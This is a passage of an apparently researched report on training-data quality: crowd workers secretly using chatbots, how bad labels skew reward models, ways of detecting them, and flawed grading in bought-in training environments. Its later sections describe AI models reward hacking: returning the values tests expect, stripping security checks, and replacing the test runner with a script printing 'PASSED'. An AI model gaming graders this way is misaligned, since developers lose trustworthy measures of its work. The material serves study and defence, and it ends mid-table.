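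Better figures exist for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each in June 2023 to summarise a medical abstract, a task the researchers expected to take about four minutes. They collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers.

To detect summaries written by ChatGPT, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries generated by ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly. Of the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for these two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

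Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-generated. But the instructions did not forbid AI, so it is debatable whether workers who used it deviated from the specification.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a ban helps. The researchers gave 720 people on the platform Prolific the same kind of task and randomly varied whether the instructions discouraged AI use and whether the page made AI harder to use. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

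| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request for the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with an obstacle to using it, cut AI use by almost half. Asking them to use their own words had no detectable effect by itself. Workers also under-reported their use of AI. Of the 31 who worked suspiciously fast or copied text from ChatGPT's web page along with the answer, only 11 admitted afterwards to using it.

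*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of Prolific participants in a 2025 study said they used language models for open-ended questions. If people still under-reported their use as they did in 2023, the true share was higher.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This is the share of researchers who had seen any AI use, so it is not comparable with the 33–46% from 2023. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI-generated answers more often (60%), which may mean that others had missed them. Of the 44, 25 excluded the answers they found, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey itself.

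These figures all come from written answers, whose style can reveal that a chatbot wrote them. AI use is harder to measure in preference ratings, where a rater compares two answers and may submit only a click.

### What bad labels do to a model

The damage from bad ratings depends heavily on whether they are all bad in the same way. In the standard method, a reward model that scores one answer higher than another by d predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

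1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If careful raters prefer a safe answer to a harmful one 90% of the time, the score gap between the two answers is about 2.2 points. If 30% of the raters stop reading and choose at random, the safe answer wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 1.3. The safe answer still scores higher, but the main model gets less extra reward for giving it. If the 30% deliberately choose the opposite of what a careful rater would, the safe answer wins 66% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 0.7.

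A developer can partly make up for random ratings by buying more of them. If careful raters would split 60 to 40, the same 30% of random choices narrows the split to 57 to 43, so the developer needs about twice as many ratings to be equally sure which answer is better.

More ratings don't help if the careless raters share a habit. Suppose that, on a medical question, careful raters prefer a cautious answer to a confident one by 60 to 40. If 30% of all raters are in a hurry and always choose the confident answer, the cautious one wins only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the time. This reverses the ranking, and more ratings from the same group would only reinforce the error in the reward model.

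Overall accuracy can also hide shortcuts in safety labelling when harmful text is rare. In a batch where 5% of passages are harmful, a labeller who marks everything "harmless" without reading is right 95% of the time. If a fifth of the labellers do this, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but a fifth of the harmful passages get the wrong label. A filter trained on this batch is likely to miss more harmful text than one would expect from the overall accuracy.

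AI-written labels are not necessarily worse than human ones. Veselovsky and colleagues cited early studies in which language models outperformed crowd workers, and in one case experts, at labelling data, and models have improved greatly since. In the follow-up on Prolific, AI-written summaries kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for human summaries. Asking workers directly not to use AI also reduced the number of keywords kept in summaries that the classifier judged to be human.

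But AI-written summaries were also more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1% for the human ones. That similarity can outweigh better accuracy when a developer collects several opinions on each item. If three people each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently of each other, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three instead ask the same chatbot, which is wrong 15% of the time and gives each of them the same answer, their individual labels are more accurate but the majority vote is wrong 15% of the time.

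Accurate AI labels also don't help when the developer wants to know what people think. If raters ask ChatGPT whether its own answers are too flattering, OpenAI learns how ChatGPT judges flattery, and any blind spot in the model may survive the training meant to remove it. Where AI labels would do, a developer could get them directly from a model for much less than it pays for human labels.

When contractors use AI to write example answers for a model to imitate, they also risk causing model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text lose some of the variety in the original human writing. International Business Times pointed out that Cox's findings do not prove that this has happened to OpenAI's models. Landymore suggested that spam from Bulba might explain some of the errors in Google's AI search summaries, but had no evidence of a connection.

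### How the shortcuts came to light

Scale's supervisors were advised to use an AI detector, while the rules for reviewers on OpenAI's projects ban detectors as unreliable. Evidence from 2023 supports the ban. When Veselovsky and colleagues tested the detector GPTZero on ten ChatGPT summaries, it identified six, and OpenAI's own detector at the time caught only 26% of AI-written texts.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Under the rules, they must judge the overall pattern and must not tell contractors which signs they noticed. Withholding these signs makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for a contractor who writes quickly and uses dashes often to answer a false accusation. The researchers in the 2026 survey relied on similar clues. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned an AI-like style,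 28 mentioned speed, and nine had workers who disclosed it voluntarily.

Activity records can provide stronger evidence. According to complaints by the privacy group noyb, Outlier uses up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale says it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and that workers consent to them. Activity records like these could show that a rater pasted in an answer or never scrolled to the end of a passage. Disabling copy and paste removes one of these clues, because a worker who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no record of pasting.

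Public knowledge of this work has mostly come from leaks and from workers willing to talk. Outsiders know the motive for the sabotage that Cox reported only because the contractor confessed to it. Scale made some of its instructions public by accident. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents on projects for Google, Meta and xAI that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google's work. Outsiders can learn from such a manual what the client ordered, but they cannot use it to check the work the client received.

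## How labels are checked when the right answer is unknown

A developer has both its order and the delivered labels, so it can look for shortcuts that outsiders cannot see. The simplest check is to pick some labels at random and have an expert go over them. If a share d of the labels is bad and the expert recognises a bad label with probability e, then n checks find at least one bad label with probability

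1 − (1 − d·e)^n

If 5% of the labels in a batch are bad, an expert who always recognises bad labels will find at least one in a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. If the expert recognises only half of them, the chance falls to about 78%. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Finding one bad label shows that the batch isn't perfect, but it gives a poor estimate of d, the true share of bad labels. One bad label in 60 is compatible with a share from about 0.04% to 9%, and the upper figure doubles if the expert misses half of the bad labels. Experts can also reject good labels. An expert who wrongly rejects 5% of good labels will reject three, on average, in a perfect batch of 60.

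A developer also learns very little about individual workers from a sample of 60. If 100 people produced the batch, the same 95% assurance about each of them requires 60 checks per person, or 6,000 in total, which would cost $180,000 at $30 a check. On a close question, such as which of two answers is more helpful, an expert may disagree with a rater because the rater was careless or just because their tastes differ.

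### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose answer is already known, which the developer mixes into a worker's ordinary tasks without telling the worker. Experts settle the answers in advance, and the developer drops or retrains workers who get too many wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for a worker who provides 400.

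A 20-question test usually catches a worker who guesses every answer, but it often misses one who guesses only some of them. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the pass mark is 15. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes about 99% of the time, and one who guesses every answer passes about 2% of the time. A worker who does 70% of the tasks with the same 90% accuracy and guesses the rest passes about 73% of the time.

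Preference ratings often have no agreed right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) therefore proposes testing raters with pairs of answers where the better one is highly certain. Other projects use attention checks, which tell the worker which label to choose. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers put three attention checks into each bundle of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. Easy questions catch workers who don't read the task, but workers who have a chatbot answer for them will usually pass.

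An experiment with 410 crowd workers suggests that easy test questions can fail to detect large changes in how workers label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports that workers labeled quotes from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions drastically changed the workers' labels on ordinary questions. The test questions came from cases on which almost everyone in an earlier trial had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who did not.

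Gold questions also stop being useful once workers recognise them. Experts are expensive, so the pool is usually small and the same questions go to many workers. Suppose 100 workers label 10,000 passages, with three workers to a passage, and each worker also gets 17 questions from a pool of 50 gold ones. If ten workers compare the lists of items they were given, most ordinary passages will appear on none of the lists, but a typical gold question will appear on three or four.

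Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in and a server that let workers automatically pool information to identify gold questions. The system still worked against various ways of randomising gold questions or generating them by program. Workers in the experiment spent more time on the questions the system marked as gold but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. That outcome depends on the workers' goodwill, since a contractor could give the marked questions to experts and the rest to a chatbot.

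The developer can keep workers from recognising test questions by having experts check answers that workers have already given, but this takes more of the experts' time. The opposite approach is to tell workers when they are being tested and give them feedback. For locating objects in images, *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that combining tests at the start with regular tests later maintained quality better than either alone, and that warnings and bonuses improved it further. Open tests can help willing workers improve, but they also let a contractor see exactly when to be careful.

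### Repeated labels and the Dawid–Skene model

A developer can also have several people label each item and compare their answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each worker's error rates from such comparisons, even if nobody knows a single right answer:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate how often each worker gives each label when a given label is correct.
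3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item. For a label k, multiply the share of items whose true label is k by the probability that each worker would have answered as they did if k were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change.

Suppose half of all passages are harmful. A worker who is right 90% of the time calls a passage harmful, while two who are right 60% of the time call it harmless. A majority vote would label it harmless. Under the Dawid–Skene model, the odds that it is harmful are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

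Some known answers still help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from two AI classifiers and used 400 human-checked labels to set the starting estimates.

The model can underrate workers who happen to get hard items, because it has no term for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that an alternative called GLAD does have one. But GLAD gives each worker a single ability score, so it can't represent someone who often misses harmful text but rarely flags harmless text.

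A more serious weakness is that the model assumes workers make mistakes independently. Suppose three workers copy the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time, and two others read carefully and are each right 90% of the time. When the two groups disagree, the model multiplies the odds as though five people had decided separately. The chatbot's answer gets (0.85/0.15)³ ≈ 182 and the readers' answer gets (0.9/0.1)² = 81, so the model favours the chatbot by more than two to one. But the three copies are one opinion and should count only once, as 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, which means the readers are right in about 93% of these cases.

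That calculation assumes the model has each worker's true accuracy. In practice, the model has to estimate accuracy from agreement between workers, so it tends to overrate workers who always agree with each other.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied how to combine labels from AI judges whose votes aren't independent. In one example with three judges, a method that assumes independence assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it is given each judge's true accuracy. The researchers also proved that such methods can get a constant share of items wrong however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. Their method accounts for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, and it beat the older methods on three real datasets.

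Common ways of cleaning data can make shared errors worse. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), researchers collected five human labels for each task, then repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest estimated competence until agreement reached 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If most of the workers had used the same chatbot, this procedure could have removed the ones who did the work themselves. The final agreement figure is also weak evidence that the labels are good, because the researchers removed workers until they reached it.

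### Timing and activity records

The same researchers required workers to spend at least five seconds on each task. A limit this low catches only people who could hardly have read the question. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tracked how long each annotation took and removed the clearly rushed ones. Velutharambath and colleagues pointed out that very fast work is a good reason to exclude an answer whether or not the worker used AI. But time checks can miss a worker who gets an answer from a chatbot in ten seconds and leaves the page open for another three minutes.

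Records of copying are more specific, but still far from proof that a worker used AI. In a 2023 study on Prolific by Veselovsky and colleagues, a classifier marked 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker had not. Some people copy a passage just to keep it beside them while they write.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* reports flagging anyone who selected and copied text, and blocking known AI agents that can operate a web browser. But it warns that no protocol can completely rule out AI use. For instance, a worker who photographs the screen with a phone leaves no trace in the browser.

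### AI-text detectors

Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, only five had used an AI-text detector. Detectors perform much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when a person and a model write it together. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models both problems by letting users hand part of a task to the AI and then edit the result to avoid detection.

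These detectors cannot work on multiple-choice labels, because a click has no wording, but a long series of ratings can still form a pattern. AI judges tend to favour longer, more complex or more confident answers. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a program called J-Detector to look for such preferences using only the ratings and the texts the worker rated. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of AI ratings it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

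J-Detector scored above 99% when it was given four judgements at a time and each judgement rated an answer on several qualities. The best version scored 74% on simple preferences between two answers. The score on preferences rose from 63.9% for a single judgement to 85.0% for groups of 16. Reducing the rating scale to its coarsest form cut the score from 72.9% to 57.7%. When the ratings came from a mixture of AI models, the score on judgements that rated several qualities fell from 99.8% to 66.9%.

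J-Detector also must be trained on examples of human and AI ratings, and it did worse with models whose answers people tend to prefer. It might help a developer that collects detailed ratings, but it is much weaker on the simple choices common in preference training.

### Agreement beyond the AI's answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for multiple-choice labels that needs neither right answers nor training examples. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers match or predict those of others. The developer first gets its own AI labels, so that it can discount any agreement that an AI could have produced:

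1. Have a chatbot answer the questions, which gives each one an AI label Z, and group the questions by Z.
2. For each question a worker answered, pick a random peer who answered it too. Add 1 if they agree.
3. Pick a random question from the same group that the peer answered. Subtract 1 if the worker's answer to the first question agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
4. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their share of the questions.

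If there are more than two possible answers, two different answers can also count as agreeing. Answers h and l agree if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict, given Z:

P(h, l | Z) − P(h | Z) × P(l | Z) > 0

Suppose careful readers think only half of the passages that the chatbot labelled "harmful" are harmful. Two careful readers agree on 80% of these passages. When their answers for different passages are compared, they agree 50% of the time by chance. Each reader's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

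Two workers who copy Z both answer "harmful" every time. Their answers match 100% of the time, both on the same passage and across different passages, so they score 0. A copier paired with a careful reader also scores 0, as does a worker who clicks at random or always chooses "harmless". Cheating peers lower a careful reader's expected score, which drops from 0.30 to 0.24 if a fifth of the peers are copiers.

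#### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved two results. The stronger one covers every way of cheating, but it requires Z to account for almost everything that the cheaters' AI answers share with each other and with the truth. This assumption failed in their tests. Even when Z and the cheaters' answers came from the same model, separate samples remained correlated after allowing for Z.

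The weaker result covers only workers who, on each question, either answer honestly or give an answer that doesn't depend on their own judgement, such as a guess or the AI's choice. It requires honest answers to have more in common with each other, after allowing for Z, than AI answers have with each other or with honest answers. This condition generally held when Z came from the model the cheaters used. The exception was GPT-4's preference ratings, which had slightly more in common with each other than people's did.

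#### How well it worked

The researchers used two sets of real labels. In the first, five crowd workers had judged whether each of 3,459 social-media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary raters and two experts had each used a five-point scale to show which AI answer they preferred in each of 10,461 pairs.

Neither dataset records who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated the real labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied an AI model on every question. Others answered at random in the usual proportions. A third kind gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the workers.

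The table compares the method with Dawid–Skene. Each figure is the probability that a random honest worker scores higher than a random cheater, so 0.5 is chance. A tenth of trials fell below the figure in brackets.

| Labels | Model copied | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | GPT-4 | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
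| Toxic | GPT-4 | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | GPT-4 | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| Preferences | GPT-3.5 | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Preferences | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.88) |

The new method was more consistent, although Dawid–Skene did better on preferences when the cheaters copied a weaker model. Dawid–Skene also works well when there are few cheaters or when each uses a different model, because their answers then stand out. But when the cheaters copied GPT-4 on preferences, it ranked them above honest workers more than half the time in the worst tenth of trials.

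A developer usually won't know which model the cheaters used. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately with labels from each likely model and keeping the lowest score. The method usually did better with AI labels for only half of the questions than with none.

A score of 0.85 means a cheater still outranks an honest worker in 15% of comparisons, so a worker's low score is a reason to check their work more closely, not to fire them. The tests also relied on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small models, all much weaker than current ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI becomes much better than people at a task, because any agreement among people beyond Z may then come from shared mistakes.

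#### How a worker can escape

The easiest way to avoid detection is to cheat only some of the time. In the example with careful readers, a worker who copies Z on 30% of questions and reads the rest has an expected score of 0.21 instead of 0.30. The workers who judged comments answered 73 questions each on average. With that many questions and one random peer for each, luck typically moves a score by about 0.075 in either direction, which can easily hide most of the difference.

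Blending the two sources on each question is harder to detect. A worker could read a passage, ask a chatbot as well, and answer "harmless" only if that is both their own judgment and the chatbot's answer. The worker's answer still depends on reading the passage, so it keeps much of the agreement that the method rewards. It can also gain agreement from whatever the chatbots' answers share beyond Z if other workers blend in the same way. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which two workers who blend score higher than two honest workers, by about 14% for one choice of numbers.

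They consider such blending complex and unrealistic for people who want to save effort. That seems right for someone who reads every passage and then applies a fixed rule. But a tired rater who forms a quick opinion and uses a chatbot's answer in doubtful cases is also blending, and this saves time.

### Who checks the reviewers

Developers often rely on a contractor's reviewers to catch bad labels, but reviewers can be as short of time as the labelers. If reviewers approve labels without reading them, the records will look the same as if they had carefully checked an excellent batch.

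Reviewers may also miss errors because they see the existing label first. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the majority view of five workers who saw no suggestions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. This rose to 81–87% when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the page displayed them.

Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers. Occurrences of one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. These were ordinary crowd workers on a subjective task, so experts might resist suggestions better. But the experiment shows why a reviewer's agreement with a label can be poor evidence that the label is right.

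*PrivacyAlign* reduced this problem by having people commit to their own judgement before they saw an AI's analysis, then letting them revise that judgement. An AI model also scored how specific each worker's written explanations were, and the researchers manually reviewed workers who gave many poor ones. This would catch explanations like "A is better", but a worker could easily use a chatbot to write something more specific.

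Adding reviewers helps only if they don't share a bias. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals make the odds that a label is correct nine times higher. But if the reviewers all favour long answers and the wrong label is for a long answer, they may approve it 90% of the time too, in which case their approvals are no evidence that the label is correct.

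In November 2026, Yang, Liwang and colleagues published a method in *JABER* for checking labels when the right answer is unknown. It tracks the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the reviewers share a bias. After each judgement, it calculates whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the item for a final decision or leave it unresolved. A fresh label can help when another review would not, because the new worker chooses an answer instead of approving an existing one.

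In simulations with shared bias, the method reduced the combined cost of errors and checks by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with a version that tracked the two probabilities separately. It is guaranteed to make the best choices only if the developer already knows how the judges behave.

A developer can partly measure how well reviewers catch wrong labels. It can plant wrong labels among those awaiting review, as gold questions for the reviewers, or have its own experts relabel some approved items without seeing the existing labels. Suppose a contractor reports that its reviewers rejected 20 of 1,000 labels, all of them wrong, and the developer's experts find 8 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 from the 980 that passed. That suggests the reviewers missed about 78 wrong labels and caught only about a fifth of the errors.

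## Bought-in training environments and faulty graders

A training environment is easier to test than a preference rating because the developer can run it. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, that should make it fairly safe to buy. The weak point is the grader, which may score every attempt sensibly during the developer's tests but still reward cheating once a model has had thousands of attempts to find a flaw.

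### What a delivery contains and what it costs

A contractor delivers a simulated workplace, a set of tasks and a grader for each task. The workplace might be a copy of Airbnb's website with invented listings. One task could be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for a given city and dates, and its grader would compare the model's answer with the correct one. A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment, usually a snapshot of a software project, often has only one, such as fixing a bug. Its grader runs tests that the model cannot see, and a reference solution shows that passing them is possible.

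In January 2026 Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people from environment start-ups and AI developers in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task might cost $20,000, but rarely does. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Two founders said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Under an exclusive deal, no other customer can discover the environment's faults.

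Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies. Almost all were young firms with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so they had little reputation to protect, though losing even one customer would hurt them. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen such companies and makes them follow set technical frameworks in most fields. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which would come to several million dollars at $20,000 each.

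Labelling companies have also moved into training environments. A Scale AI manager said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In the same month, Bespoke Labs, another environment maker, raised $40 million from investors including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), so people at possible customers now have a stake in a supplier.

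Developers buy environments, build their own or take them from public collections. Reflection, an American AI company, used all three sources for its model Beam. It gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection described the bought-in tasks as difficult and high-quality but expensive. The public ones needed extensive filtering.

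### Where a contractor can save

A proper copy of a website reproduces its filters, forms and error messages. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that everyone instead has an AI write a buggy copy, and that many environments are useless as a result. If the date filter on a copy of Airbnb doesn't work, a model may fail a task even though it did everything right.

A contractor can save money on graders by reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Many public coding tasks come from real changes to open-source software, and the grader runs the tests that came with the change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that such tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every possible solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions led two AI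 systems to report an app's name as "Sample.app", while the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Another task asked for a way to store and retrieve data, but the tests covered only error cases, so a storage function that did nothing passed.

Some tasks have no solution, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions contradict the grader. A contractor finds this out only if somebody tries to solve the task, and paying an expert to do that is expensive.

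The largest saving may come from having an AI write the tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about contractors doing this, asking, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" AI-written tasks can be good, and Reflection built many of its own this way, but they need checking. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports an audit of AI-generated web environments. In the raw environments, 12.4% of tasks were infeasible even though an automatic check had marked them feasible. More thorough checking and repair reduced this to 2.3%. A contractor that skips this extra work saves the cost of it and delivers something that looks much the same.

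An AI can also turn one task into fifty by changing names and wording. Reflection removed near-copies by comparing overlapping sequences of seven characters, but acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases. For command-line tasks, Reflection also compared meaning.

A faulty task does not prove that anyone cut costs. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to cheating, so even a careful contractor will deliver some bad ones. A grader that can be cheated may also meet the specification, if the developer asked for 1,000 coding tasks with passing reference solutions and didn't mention resistance to cheating.

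### How a loose grader teaches cheating

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a difficult coding task. Sixty-two are honest but fail, so they score 0. In the other two, the model recognises the values used in the tests and returns the expected answers, so they score 1. The average is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so each cheating attempt has an advantage of 5.6 and each honest one −0.18. Training therefore reinforces each instance of a cheat more strongly when the cheat is rarer.

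If all 64 attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. An unsolvable task with a sound grader therefore wastes compute but teaches the model no bad habits, because every attempt fails. If the grader is loose, only attempts that cheat can pass, so cheating is all the model can learn from the task.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often wrong solutions end up in training data. SWE-smith, a public collection, contains 5,016 attempts that researchers kept because they passed their tests, then used to train an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of these solutions alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case that the task description covered. An AI reviewer judged most of the differences harmless or unclear, but classed 6.9% of the 873 solutions as wrong. In a second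 collection, 5.4% were classed as wrong. No person checked these verdicts, and a different AI reviewer would have raised the 6.9% to about 10%.

One of the wrong solutions removed security checks from a program that issues login tokens. Another added a special rule for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked. The model then trained on both as examples of good work.

### Acceptance tests for environments

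Reflection put its command-line tasks, both bought-in and home-made, through a series of checks:

1. Run the reference solution five times and an attempt that does nothing five times. The reference must score 1.0 every time and the empty attempt 0.0.
2. Have an AI judge make more than 15 checks, such as whether the grader tests what the instructions ask for.
3. Let a strong model attempt the task several times, and discard the task if it never succeeds.
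4. Have an AI judge read the successful attempts for signs of cheating or faults in the environment.
5. Tell another AI agent to get full marks without solving the task, using a list of known cheats. Discard the task if it succeeds.

The opening check takes little work and catches graders that are completely broken, but it is worse at finding unreliable ones. If a grader wrongly rejects the reference solution 10% of the time, the chance of seeing this in five runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A very loose grader can also pass easily. If the task is to write a correct financial report, a grader that checks only whether a report exists will give the reference solution 1 and the empty attempt 0.

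#### A minimum pass rate

Barber and Denain's interviewees often wanted a model to succeed on a task in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. This requirement excludes many unsolvable tasks, but also some good ones. A fair task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts and an 8% chance in 128.

The minimum also gives a contractor a reason to loosen graders. If nobody can solve a task, the contractor can spend hours repairing it or relax the grader until a few attempts pass. Either approach meets the minimum, but relaxing the grader is cheaper. A pass rate is therefore useful only if someone also checks how the attempts passed.

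#### A blind solve

A founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate may be acceptable if a second person has solved it blind, without seeing the answer. Dan and colleagues used blind solves to check repairs to a public set of coding tasks. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the revised instructions, and the team kept the revision only if that program passed the hidden tests. This finds missing requirements, which a task's author can easily overlook because they already know the answer. A loose grader would still go undetected, because it passes correct solutions too.

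Dan and colleagues' 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $200 per task, as much as the cheapest tasks sell for. A contractor therefore has an incentive to skip the blind solve or show the second person the answer, and could record the task as "solved" either way. The developer can guard against this by hiring its own people to solve a random sample of tasks.

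#### Looking for cheats

Some cheats interfere with the grader itself. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks on the old version of their tasks by replacing Python, which ran the tests, with a program that printed "PASSED". The remedy is to copy only the finished work into a clean environment and grade it there.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 102 command-line tasks. When asked to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of attempts. Separating the grader cut this to 30.1%. A weaker model then repeatedly attacked each grader while a second agent repaired it, which lowered the rate to 12.1%. Honest attempts still succeeded 91.2% of the time, down from 93.1%. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts on the repaired tasks.

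The result of such a test depends on the attacker. Rajan had AI models write wrong solutions for 49 well-known coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one that passed on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Both models saw part of the correct fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. Some of the solutions Rajan counted as wrong may have been valid alternatives. Even so, a task can legitimately pass an acceptance test and become hackable later, when the developer trains a more capable model on it.

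AI judges are a weak substitute for running the code. Rajan had an AI write extra tests to block the cheats, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. In one trial, an AI judge concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running them confirmed only one. A contractor's report that an AI approved its tasks is therefore poor evidence by itself. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used one AI agent to build environments and another to audit them, and told the auditor to treat the builder as an adversary and distrust its comments, claims and unverified screenshots.

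### Faults in public tasks

Developers do not publish defect rates for the environments they buy. The nearest outside evidence comes from benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks and graders that researchers use to compare models. OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks, the first in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Zeng and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on five sets of command-line tasks. *Veritas* (2026) looked for faults in graders and confirmed them by running example solutions.

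| Tasks | Audit | Fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 hard tasks | OpenAI | Rejects correct solutions | At least 59.4% |
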